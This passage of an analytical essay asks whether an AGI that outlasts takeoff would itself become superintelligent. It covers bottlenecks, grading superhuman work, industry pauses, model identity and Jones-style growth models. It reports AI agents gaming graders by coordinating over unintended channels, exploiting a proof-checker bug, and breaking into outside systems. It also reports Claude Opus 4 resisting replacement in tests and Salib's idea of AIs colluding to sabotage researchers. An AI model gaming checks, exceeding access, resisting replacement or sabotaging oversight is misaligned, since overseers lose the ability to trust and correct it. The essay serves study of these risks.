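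Thorstad uses the same points against Chalmers and Bostrom. Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average person comes from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Bostrom's explosive model assumes that AI gets easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent. He based this on a supposed history of systems doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, and that doubling hardware doesn't double intelligence. These are good objections to a rapid explosion, but they are much weaker against the argument from time, which only requires improvements to continue.

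### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI should be seen as a potential superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they count as "normal" even though both transformed society.

Much of their case is about diffusion, the gradual spread of a technology into everyday use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing new AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. O'Reilly reports Narayanan's example of how far use can lag behind capability: on a given day, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users had been using its reasoning models. Narayanan doesn't expect recursive self-improvement, if it happens, to be an exception to these patterns.

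He may well be right about the economy, but slow diffusion limits AI's effect on the world rather than how capable it becomes. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* draws the same distinction, between models improving themselves and industries putting them to use. A company could train a superintelligence while most firms were still learning to use earlier models. Diffusion could affect capability indirectly, because revenue helps pay for chips. If customers adopted AI too slowly to justify the spending, investment would fall and progress would slow, though it could pick up again once adoption rose.

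*AI as Normal Technology* also makes the more radical claim that "superintelligence" is an incoherent idea because it confuses capability with power, and that humans owe their power to tools rather than raw intelligence. This is a fair criticism of definitions that require an AI to be able to take over the world, but it has less force against the working definition, which compares performance and doesn't mention power.

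In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their argument about diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after their essay. They still expected product development, organisational change and regulation to slow AI's economic impact. In another post, they and several colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. They found that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. But they accepted that the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck. Neither post predicts that AI capabilities will stop improving.

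### Seven bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues list seven things that could slow or block the path from AGI to superintelligence, with possible ways around each. They consider it an open question how much each of the seven matters. The last column of the table shows how each applies to a surviving system.

| Bottleneck | What might overcome it | Likely effect on a surviving system |
|---|---|---|
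| Developers run out of good training data | Simulations, data that AI generates, and methods that need less data | Slows it |
| Money, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Revenue from AI, greater efficiency and more construction | Slows it, perhaps for decades |
| Neural networks of today's kind aren't enough | New methods, which AI could help to find | Stops it until somebody finds a better method |
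| Research gets harder | AI researchers that are cheap to run and choose better experiments | Slows it |
| AI can't form new concepts (the abstraction barrier) | Large groups of AIs, or learning from direct interaction with the world | Could stop individual systems |
| Nobody can grade superhuman work (the evaluation problem) | Tests that AI creates, and AI help for human graders | Could stop it wherever work is hard to check |
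| People slow AI down deliberately | Economic, political and military competition | Stops it for as long as the limit holds |

Developers may run out of high-quality text later this decade. Training a model on its own unfiltered output can make it worse, but Genewein and colleagues point to a better method, in which a model uses extra computing power to improve its answers and then trains on the improved ones. AlphaZero learned in a similar way. An AGI could also learn from simulations, which produce more data when run on more computers.

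AI researchers are easy to copy, which could offset the growing difficulty of research. A company could more than match the eighteen-fold rise in research effort on chips by running about 20 times as many AI researchers. It could do this within hours if it moved computers from other work, or within weeks if it installed new ones. But copying multiplies only the thinking, so the extra researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

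The third bottleneck is weaker for a surviving system than it first appears, because if an AGI already exists, the methods that produced it were good enough to reach the level of a typical human. Those methods could still stop producing improvements before superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues list several flaws that might be fundamental, such as AI systems making up facts or failing to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. These problems have become less serious with each generation of models, but nobody knows whether that will continue.

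### Who can grade superhuman work?

An AI can't improve itself for long unless something distinguishes improvements from mistakes. Suppose a surviving system proposes 100 changes to its successor, and 10 would help and 90 would hurt, each by the same amount. A test that is right 95% of the time would approve, on average, 9.5 of the good changes and 4.5 of the bad ones, so the successor would be better. At 90% accuracy, the test would approve 9 of each, and the gains and losses would cancel out. At 60%, it would approve 6 good changes and 36 bad ones, and the successor would be much worse. These numbers are invented, but self-improvement could stall in this way even if the AI never ran out of good ideas.

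Today developers can often compare an AI's answers with those of experts. This stops working once the AI is better than the experts, and people become too slow to check its answers even when they are still able to. Genewein and colleagues say that designing a practical test for *general* superhuman intelligence is an unsolved problem. For example, testing their own threshold for superintelligence directly would mean employing tens of thousands of experts for ten years.

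Automated graders are faster, but AI can learn to exploit them. Genewein and colleagues describe a pattern in recent incidents involving large groups of agents. When ordinary methods fail, the agents start to coordinate, sometimes through communication channels nobody meant to give them, and look for other ways to satisfy the grader. The grader mostly fails to detect this because its designers wrote it to assess behaviour they expected.

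They also describe a 2026 case study in which agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the automated proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. News of the trick spread, and other agents used it on problems they couldn't solve. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to punish the cheats or get the experimenters to step in. The case is particularly worrying because mathematics is one of the easiest fields in which to check results.

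Genewein and colleagues suggest two general solutions. The first is to automate the creation of tests. For example, AIs could compete against each other, or one AI could set problems for another. It is hard to ensure that such tests measure general ability rather than skill at the tests. The second is to give AI an open-ended goal that requires general intelligence, such as making scientific progress. Success at such a goal is harder to fake, but results are rare, so the feedback is slow and noisy.

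If neither solution worked well, a surviving system could become superhuman at games, programming and formal mathematics while barely improving at diplomacy or long-term planning. It would be too uneven to count as a superintelligence. This is a more plausible cause of a long plateau than a shortage of data or chips, because having more of either wouldn't help anyone tell which changes were improvements.

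Still, the difficulty of evaluation probably wouldn't stop progress for good. People eventually find out whether a medicine works or a forecast comes true. If it took ten years to learn whether a plan had worked, a lineage that could improve only by testing such plans might need a decade for each round of improvement. Evaluation would be a permanent barrier only for abilities whose results nobody can ever check, and it would also be hard to say what being superhuman meant for those abilities.

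### Can AI form new concepts?

The abstraction barrier is a hypothesis from Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the DeepMind report. Current models learn mainly from text in which people have already divided the world into concepts such as force, gene and inflation. The models are very good at combining these concepts, but they may be unable to form new ones from raw observations. If so, rapid progress on benchmarks may only show that AI is mastering what people can already describe and check, and progress could slow sharply at the edge of human knowledge.

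Genewein and colleagues illustrate this by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as models get today, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, because it would have no concept of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has proposed an easier version, in which an AI gets the information Einstein had in the early 1900s and has to come up with general relativity. He said in 2025 that AI clearly couldn't do this yet.

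The thought experiment about Newton may be too hard a test for a single system. No person got from pre-Newtonian science to general relativity alone, and humanity took more than two centuries after Newton to get there. A fairer test would give many copies of the model time to run experiments, publish results and build on each other's work. Hassabis's version is a better comparison because one person did take the step it tests.

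The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploring an existing set of ideas, and creating an entirely new way of thinking. Today's AI may lack the third. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol surprised experts, but it was a move in a game that people had invented. A proof can be extremely difficult without requiring a new concept, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that even the new theorems AI has proved mostly belong to the first two kinds.

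Whether the barrier would stop a surviving system depends on the barrier's cause. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't discover fundamentally new concepts without an "experiencing agent" to connect symbols with physical reality. If he is right, more computing power won't overcome the barrier. But people could still supply the concepts, so a lineage that worked with human scientists might continue to improve at roughly the pace of human science.

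A milder version of the hypothesis is that AI needs to learn from sensors and experiments rather than from text. Robots and automated laboratories might then overcome the barrier, but they would be limited by the speed of physical processes. An AI might propose a thousand biological mechanisms in an afternoon, but the cells needed to test them would grow no faster than they do now. Genewein and colleagues expect this to slow self-improvement to roughly the speed of empirical science.

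Even a permanent barrier to forming new concepts might not keep a system below the working definition of superintelligence. Most expert work uses existing concepts, and an AI could far outdo the best lawyers, programmers and doctors at it without inventing a new one. The system could still qualify if forming concepts is among the few tasks that "nearly every" leaves out. The higher DeepMind threshold is harder to meet without new concepts, since entire research fields do form them when they have ten years to work on a problem. Genewein and colleagues suggest running more copies as a way around the barrier, but this might not help if none of the copies could form the concept that a problem required.

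### Deliberate limits

People could also stop AI progress on purpose. Governments could choose to set a limit between AGI and superintelligence, whereas a technical limit would fall there only by chance. Genewein and colleagues list misuse, accidents, military or political abuse and public backlash as possible reasons to do so. They cite evidence that many people support regulation even if it delays some of AI's benefits.

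AI developers stopped some of their work in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, as *Path to Astra* records. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026), the company will resume once it is confident it has additional safeguards.

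These pauses are much too short and narrow to count as a stall, which has to last a year. Each company stopped only its own work, and its competitors could carry on.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a broader plan to put outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry and cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, the only one a company can take alone, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI says fully autonomous self-improvement should wait until the company can do it safely. This condition delays superintelligence without ruling it out, because the reason for waiting disappears if the safety work succeeds. Even the agreement between the United States and China in *AI 2040: Plan A* only postpones superintelligence until 2040.

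The US government has resisted even a temporary limit. In late September, President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026).

Competition makes any limit harder to keep. Genewein and colleagues argue that countries which adopt powerful technologies tend to gain influence over those that refuse, and that developers may move to wherever the rules are weakest. Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons. Preventing their spread has taken a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though they depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI requires no equivalent material, its main techniques are public, and rival countries can match the leading systems within months. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore expect limits on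 the spread of AI to erode constantly.

### How long, and over whom?

A limit would keep a surviving system below superintelligence permanently only if the limit never collapsed. If it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have only about an 8% chance of lasting fifty years. At 1% a year, the chance would be about 61%. For an even chance of lasting a century, the yearly risk would have to stay below about 0.7%, even during wars, elections and changes of government in the countries that mattered.

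The limit would also have to cover more people every year. Suppose the training run needed for superintelligence costs $10 billion when the limit begins, so only a few companies and governments can afford it. At the long-run rate of improvement that Genewein and colleagues give for chips, the same run would cost about $170 million ten years later. If algorithms also kept getting three times as efficient each year, it would cost about $5 million after only five years, and thousands of organisations could afford it. Governments could slow both trends by restricting chip production and research, but they would then have to police chip factories and universities as well as AI companies.

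Stored AGIs would need supervision too. Anyone with a private copy and enough hardware could use it to develop better training methods, which would further reduce the resources needed for the forbidden training run. A limit that covered only the largest training runs would not restrict this research.

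## The case that a successor becomes superintelligent instead

A stored AGI could help someone develop a superintelligence and still be the same AGI afterwards. On this view, superintelligence may well arrive, either at the end of takeoff or long after a stall, but in a newer system. AI companies already get better AI mostly by training new models and retiring old ones.

### What happens to old models

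Developers usually retire models because of cost. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models, so the company has to retire old models as it releases new ones.

A model can still exist after it is retired. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of every model it uses significantly internally from now on, for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that he had seen no other AI lab go this far.

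Claude Opus 3 shows what survival can look like. Anthropic released it in March 2024 and retired it on 5 January 2026, but Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users can still talk to it and that developers can ask for access. The company even gave it a newsletter for weekly essays. Opus 3 is not an AGI, but an AGI could outlast takeoff in the same way, working alongside much more capable successors without becoming more capable itself. In an interview about its retirement, Opus 3 expressed the hope that its "spark" would "endure in some form to light the way for future models". (Anthropic warns that the context of such interviews can bias the answers.)

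Anthropic's promise to keep model weights may not hold for the models most relevant here. *On model weight preservation* argues that Anthropic should break the promise if a model became dangerous enough, for example at making biological weapons or at improving itself, because somebody might steal the weights or the model might copy them out of the company. An AGI that could make itself superintelligent would be an obvious candidate for deletion. The paper calls the promise a good precedent but expresses doubt that keeping the weights directly benefits the model itself very much. The size of that benefit depends partly on what "the model itself" means.

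### Which system is the same one?

Suppose a developer has an AGI called Alder. The developer then trains a new model from scratch, sells it as Alder, hands it all the notes that the old model made in five years of work, and tries to give it the same goals. If the new model is superintelligent, has Alder become superintelligent?

If a system is identified by its weights, the original Alder has not become superintelligent, because its weights are still on a disk, unchanged. By that standard, the result would also have been a new model if the developer had kept training the old weights instead. A looser rule would allow a system to survive small changes, as a person does. But small changes add up, and after fifty rounds of retraining, Alder might have no more in common with the original than a model trained from scratch.

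If the name determines which system is Alder, then Alder has become superintelligent. This is easy to check, but we learn almost nothing from it, because the developer could have given the name to a model it bought from a competitor.

Memory is a better test. If a new model inherited Alder's notes, a customer whose projects Alder had handled for years would probably feel that the same assistant had become much cleverer. But the developer could give the notes to two new models at once. The two could then develop differently, and they can't both be Alder unless they are also the same system as each other. So memory shows which system a new one descends from, which isn't quite the same as showing that they are one system.

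If we judge by goals, the answer depends on whether the training worked. Goals matter most for predicting what an AI will do, because an AI that cares about some outcome has reason to care whether later systems will pursue it, whichever weights they run on. But goals don't pick out a single system either, since two unrelated AIs could both aim to cure malaria.

Weights are the right test for following one model, while descent is the right test for following a lineage. If the superintelligence comes from the surviving system's own lineage, the lineage will have become superintelligent, even though a successor will have replaced the model. The two answers conflict only when the superintelligence comes from another lineage. If five developers had equally good AGIs and were equally likely to reach superintelligence first, each lineage would have a 20% chance of producing the first superintelligence,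 though the others might produce one later.

### Would an AGI want to improve itself?

So far the developer has made all the decisions. An AGI that could do AI research might have some say in whether to improve itself, build something better or do neither.

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design will tend to improve themselves unless somebody explicitly counteracts the tendency. He has in mind an AI that chooses actions it expects to serve its goals. Changing its own software is unusually valuable to such an AI because the benefits last. A chess program that found a way to learn more from each game would play better in every later game. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, such as running a warehouse or finding new drugs. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, similarly argues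 that whatever you want, you can probably get more of it by being smarter.

An AI that is forbidden to improve itself might build something close to a successor instead. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture from the previous year, Omohundro predicts that a capable AI would treat any barrier as a problem to solve. If its designers gave it a revulsion to changing its own code, it might build other agents to do the computations that it couldn't do itself.

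But Omohundro's argument also gives an AI a reason to be careful, because a change to its goals would last too. If an AI that loved books came to want to burn them, it would spend the rest of its existence working against what it originally valued. He therefore expects AIs to study themselves in detail and make their goals explicit before they change anything. This assumes that an AI can identify its goals and preserve them in the improved version.

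The law professor Peter Salib doubts that it could. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AIs capable of improving themselves would have good reasons not to. People fear superintelligence because its goals might conflict with theirs, and it would be powerful enough to get its way. An AGI has the same reason to fear a more capable AI, including one that it builds or turns into. (Salib treats words such as "fear" as shorthand. His argument needs only an AI that acts as if it had fears.)

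His example is an AI that makes paper clips. It could build a better AI and give it a copy of its goal. But if the goal is to maximise the clips that *it* makes, the new AI will count only its own clips, and the two will compete for metal.

Suppose the AI avoids this by retraining itself, so that there is only ever one of them. Training still may not produce the goal that it rewards. The original AI might have come to value bending metal, because bending metal into paper clips was how it earned rewards. The retrained version might discover that casting clips is quicker, and come to value casting instead. It would make more paper clips, but the original never valued paper clips themselves, so by the original's standards the change would be a disaster.

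AIs have learned the wrong goal in experiments. Salib describes one in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, and the AI learned to pick up all of them. When the researchers then put it somewhere with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before it opened the last chest, although it needed only half of them. An AI would have to find its real goals before it could pass them on, and they are spread across billions of weights that nobody knows how to read.

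Some improvements look safer. Exact copies have the same goals as the original, though if those goals refer to "me", each copy is a rival. Faster chips don't change the weights. Salib considers them a fairly low-risk kind of self-improvement, but he thinks the AI might have to do something as conspicuous as building a chip factory, and that thinking much faster could itself change its priorities. His argument is weak here because an AGI's owner can buy faster chips and run more copies without asking it, and a surviving system would most need copies and speed to meet DeepMind's higher bar for superintelligence.

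Salib also argues that whether an AI improves itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: seeing the risk, improving AI, and aligning the improved AI with its own goals. He predicts that they will arrive in that order, since most people can understand the risk, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. If so, progress should level off at around human level until somebody solves alignment, at least if the AIs have any say. This would be what Chalmers calls a motivational defeater. If alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, the AI could improve itself immediately, but then we would expect people to have solved alignment already.

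The evidence so far is mixed. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, especially by a model with different values. Anthropic found that it strongly preferred ethical means but turned to harmful ones when the scenario left no others. This is roughly the aversion Salib predicts. But Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its own retirement, and OpenAI's older models helped generate the training data for GPT-6 Astra. None of these models had to decide whether to build a superintelligence that might work against it.

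### Trusting a successor

An AI with Salib's worries would want some guarantee of how a successor will behave before building it. It can't get one by predicting everything the successor will do. Fallenstein and Soares point out that a self-improving agent has to reason about smarter successors in abstract terms, because an agent that could predict their actions in detail would already be as smart as they are.

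In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an idealised form of the problem. They looked for "tiling" agents, which would approve of building successors on the same pattern as themselves, much as identical tiles cover a floor. If such an agent were safe, its safety could carry over to every later generation.

An AGI might act only when it has proved that an action is safe, and try to build a successor that follows the same policy. It can't check the successor's future actions one by one, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves to be safe really is safe. If the successor uses the same rules of proof, the AGI has to guarantee that its own rules are reliable.

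A theorem by the logician Martin Löb makes this impossible. For any rules of proof that can handle basic arithmetic, if the rules prove "if these rules prove X, then X is true", then they also prove X. So if they proved that claim for every statement X, they would prove every statement, including that 0 equals 1, and a proof of safety would mean nothing.

The AGI could still vouch for a successor with weaker rules, one that can prove fewer things. But that successor could vouch only for one with still weaker rules, so each generation would be able to prove less than the last. According to *A simple model of the Loebstacle*, the strongest patches for this problem lead to contradictions, and weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination, in which each agent leaves a job to a successor it trusts and none of them ever does it.

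This is a poor reason to expect a permanent halt. People can't prove that they will still be honest next year, but they have enough experience of themselves to make plans. An AGI could build a successor, test it for months and accept some risk. But the risk adds up over generations. If an AGI could be 99% sure that each generation would keep its goals, it could be about 90% sure that they would survive ten generations but only 37% sure that they would survive a hundred. So ordinary testing might be enough if superintelligence is a few generations away, but not if it is hundreds away.

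The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes formal results on goal preservation as conditional and limited to idealised agents. It adds that an AI that revises how it improves itself may also relax its standards for accepting later changes, so earlier guarantees need checking again. The survey cites recent evidence that alignment can shift over a fairly short series of updates, and nobody yet knows how well alignment would last over a long one.

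### If most AGIs refused

An AGI's refusal to build a successor might make little difference if other AGIs were willing to build one. In the LessWrong post *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, KvmanThinking (2025) asked how an AI could improve itself without risking its goals, unless it was already clever enough to take over the world. The commenter faul_sname replied that if 99 out of 100 AIs refused to build a more capable successor, the hundredth would build it. That AI might not care whether the successor shared its goals, or might wrongly believe that the successor would share them.

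Having many AGIs strengthens this reply, even if each is unlikely to build a successor. If each of 100 AGIs independently had a 1% chance of building one, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one did. But a hundred copies of one model might all refuse for the same reason, so the probability depends on how many different AGIs there are and how differently their developers trained them. The superintelligence's goals also depend on which AGIs build successors first. If those AGIs care least about passing on their goals, the resulting superintelligence is less likely to share the goals of a more cautious surviving system.

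KvmanThinking objected that an AI with goals would nearly always care whether its successor shared them, so the hundredth AI would be a very strange one. But today's AI agents may already be strange in this way. faul_sname pointed out that an agent asked to speed up a piece of code will usually just do it, and is very unlikely to investigate whether somebody will use the code to train a rival. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, thought AIs would tend to protect their goals after enough self-modification, but could start out as incoherent as a language model or a human. In that case, an AI might start worrying about its successors only after building several.

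Salib replies that AIs might resist together. Copies of the same model can predict one another, and different AIs might be able to prove their intentions by showing each other their code. He suggests that they might sabotage human researchers by corrupting data or adding bugs, partly because people tend to switch off obsolete models. He also expects the first AIs capable of self-improvement to be few, which would make cooperation easier. That expectation looks doubtful if, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue, rivals can match the leading systems within months. Even a successful conspiracy would have to keep working against every developer in the world.

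Developers may also decide for themselves whether to improve an AGI. Josh Snider, replying to KvmanThinking, expected that once AIs were smart enough to improve themselves, their makers would have them do it. If a company's AGI refused, the company could retrain it, use a more compliant model or have its human researchers do the work. Salib accepts that people could build superhuman AI without help from self-improving AI. His argument is about what AGIs would choose, so it is a reason to expect a plateau only if AGIs get to make that choice.

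An AGI might also solve alignment for its own successors and lose its reason to refuse, but it still need not become superintelligent itself. Salib suggests that a creator might gladly let a successor take over if the successor were perfectly aligned with the creator's priorities. This wouldn't necessarily help people, because the successor would share the AGI's goals rather than theirs.

### Beside a superintelligence

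Once takeoff is complete, an older AGI can no longer prevent superintelligence by refusing to help. If people still control the superintelligence, the AGI's owner will usually decide, within whatever limits governments set, whether to upgrade the AGI until it is superintelligent too, replace it, deliberately hold it back or leave it alone. Otherwise, the superintelligence will make that decision.

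Of these, only an upgrade makes the surviving system superintelligent, and it is probably the least common. An owner who wants a superintelligence can run another copy of the existing one, which is almost certainly easier than upgrading an older model. A hospital whose AGI has twenty years of its records could give those records to the new system. The main exception is an owner who can't get access to the existing superintelligence. If one country controlled the only one, its rivals would have a strong reason to upgrade their best AGIs.

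Somebody might also upgrade an AGI for the AGI's own benefit. Anthropic is exploring ways for past models to pursue their interests, though it doesn't commit to acting on their preferences. An AGI with that opportunity could ask to become more capable. Whoever agreed would then face the question about Alder, because an upgrade that replaced all of the AGI's weights might preserve only its notes and name.

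Owners already replace most models, usually because of cost. An AGI might also choose to be replaced. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* suggests that if two AIs have the same goals, the less capable one might decide to destroy itself so that the stronger one could take control. So an AGI might not seek an upgrade if a superintelligence with exactly the same goals already existed, since the superintelligence could pursue those goals better.

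People might hold an AGI back for the same reasons they might order a pause in AI development. They might also keep an older AGI unchanged because they understand it well and want it to check the superintelligence's work. A superintelligence with different goals would have its own reason to hold the AGI back, since the AGI might one day build a competitor. In Salib's paper clip example, the new AI has good reason to destroy its creator before its creator can destroy it. The superintelligence might also want the AGI's hardware. Omohundro expects AIs to acquire resources whatever their goals are, and those resources would include the computers that run an obsolete AGI.

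Leaving the AGI alone requires no decision. A copy that sits on a disk, costs almost nothing to keep and poses no threat will most likely be left alone. A working system that people like could also be left alone, as Opus 3 has been. But this lasts only until somebody takes an interest in the AGI again.

If a developer has published an AGI's weights, the AGI may have thousands of owners, and each can make a different choice. One might delete its copy to save money, while another keeps using its copy to sort invoices. A third might retrain its copy for years, until a descendant of the old AGI is superintelligent as well.

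## Whether self-improvement can sustain itself: the mathematics

Turning an old AGI into a superintelligence, or into the ancestor of one, takes a series of improvements. Each improvement makes the AI better at research, but the next one is usually harder to find. Economists have a standard model of these two opposing effects. It replaces "recalcitrance", which Bostrom's formula leaves unspecified, with quantities that people can try to measure.

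### The standard model

The model comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones on where economic growth comes from. In the version that Ord gives, the speed of progress depends on how many researchers there are and how much they have already achieved:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research a given amount of computing power can do, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The two exponents matter most:

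- **λ** (lambda) reflects how much is lost when researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is usually lower, because people duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 52%.
- **β** (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the percentage growth that a fixed group of researchers can achieve by about 29%. If β is 0.8, it cuts it by about 43%.

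Now suppose that AIs do all the research. The amount of research labour is then the computing power devoted to research, C, multiplied by A, because a developer who doubles the efficiency of its AI can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing L with C · A gives:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, each doubling of A doubles the number of AI researchers, which speeds up progress, but also makes the remaining ideas harder to find, which slows it down. If λ exceeds β, the first effect is larger and efficiency grows at an ever faster percentage rate. If β exceeds λ, the growth rate falls. If they are equal, efficiency keeps doubling at regular intervals. Buying more chips gives a one-off boost to the speed of progress but doesn't change which effect is larger.

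Some papers use r for the ratio λ/β, but Ord's paper uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. The two are easy to mix up because progress accelerates when r is above 1 on either definition. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1. The ratio is also called the "returns to research", because it is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

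### A loop that speeds up and a loop that slows down

Suppose a surviving AGI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, and the first doubling of its efficiency takes six months. Let λ be 0.6. If β is 0.5, each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the one before, so the second takes 5.6 months and the third 5.2. If β is 0.8, each takes about 1.15 times as long, so the second takes 6.9 months and the third 7.9. The table shows how long three gains would take.

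| Gain in efficiency | Speeding up (β = 0.5) | Constant pace (β = 0.6) | Slowing down (β = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 26 months | 30 months | 40 months |
| About 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 45 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| About a million-fold (20 doublings) | 67 months | 10 years | 50 years |

Debates about whether AI will cause an intelligence explosion are usually about whether λ exceeds β. The distance to superintelligence, which nobody knows, may matter more for the fate of a surviving system. If a 32-fold gain in efficiency is enough, the loop that slows down gets there only 14 months after the one that speeds up. If it takes a million-fold gain, the difference is more than 44 years. And if efficiency can't rise more than 20-fold, neither loop gets there, even though one of them accelerates until it hits that limit.

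Assuming that the chips stay fixed also makes the slower loop look worse than it might be. At the long-run rate of chip improvement that Genewein and colleagues give, the AGI's owner could get 1.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before for the same money. The doubling time in the slower loop would then rise from six months to about seven and stay there. If chips improved by only 10% a year, it would settle at about 29 months. So even when β exceeds λ, progress continues at a steady rate as long as computing power also keeps growing at a steady rate.

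Another limitation is that A measures efficiency rather than intelligence. If A rises 32-fold, the owner can run 32 times as many copies, but each copy may be no cleverer than before. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion". He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because the AIs could also spend some time making their successors more intelligent. More copies might be enough to meet the higher, organisation-sized bar for superintelligence, but the lower bar also requires better models.

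### Estimates of the returns to research

To estimate the returns to research, economists divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over a period when both were fairly steady. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, the returns are 1. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares his own estimate with those from four other sources. One of them, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), gives a range of 1 to 4. The other three are Davidson and Houlden (2025), Ho and Whitfill (2025), and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024).

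| Source | Evidence | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Improvement in several domains compared with growth in research input | None listed | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
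| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are slightly above 1, which would mean the loop speeds up, but only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies entirely above 1. Tadepalli's central estimate is based on efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. If efficiency had grown only 2.3-fold, the same calculation would have shown a loop that slows down.

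Efficiency growth is very hard to measure that precisely. Tadepalli combines four estimates, which range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year. The lowest comes from a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but found that most of it came from changes that help more as models get larger. The part that didn't depend on scale was about 2.6-fold over the whole period.

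If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the historical record may be a poor guide to a self-improvement loop running on fixed chips, because much of the past gain came from methods that worked better as developers bought more computing power. However, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that researchers may have looked for such methods because they expected to have more computing power every year. With fixed chips, they might have looked for and found different methods.

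Cunningham and colleagues estimate the returns to research at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index to calculate how much AI would have to help with research for the loop to sustain itself. Raising the index by one point takes about 15% more efficiency, which, with returns of 1, takes about 15% more research. So each extra point has to make AI research at least 15% more productive, or the next point will take longer than the last.

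Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point actually raises productivity by 9%. They base this on reports from engineers at Anthropic that AI had made them four times as productive, over a period in which the company's best model gained 16 points. To reach 15% a point, the engineers would have had to become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but that the gain per point is rising. They conclude that AI progress is probably not self-sustaining yet but could become so in the near future.

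### Tasks that only people can do

In the standard model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies that some number of first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The same objection applies to a surviving AGI that matches a typical person at most tasks but can't do some part of AI research at all.

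His own model therefore divides AI research into tasks, some of which only people can do. AI can become more *efficient*, so the same chips do more work on the tasks it can already do, or more *capable*, so it can do a larger share of the tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold back progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing power. With a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates indefinitely only if the returns are above 1 for both kinds of improvement.

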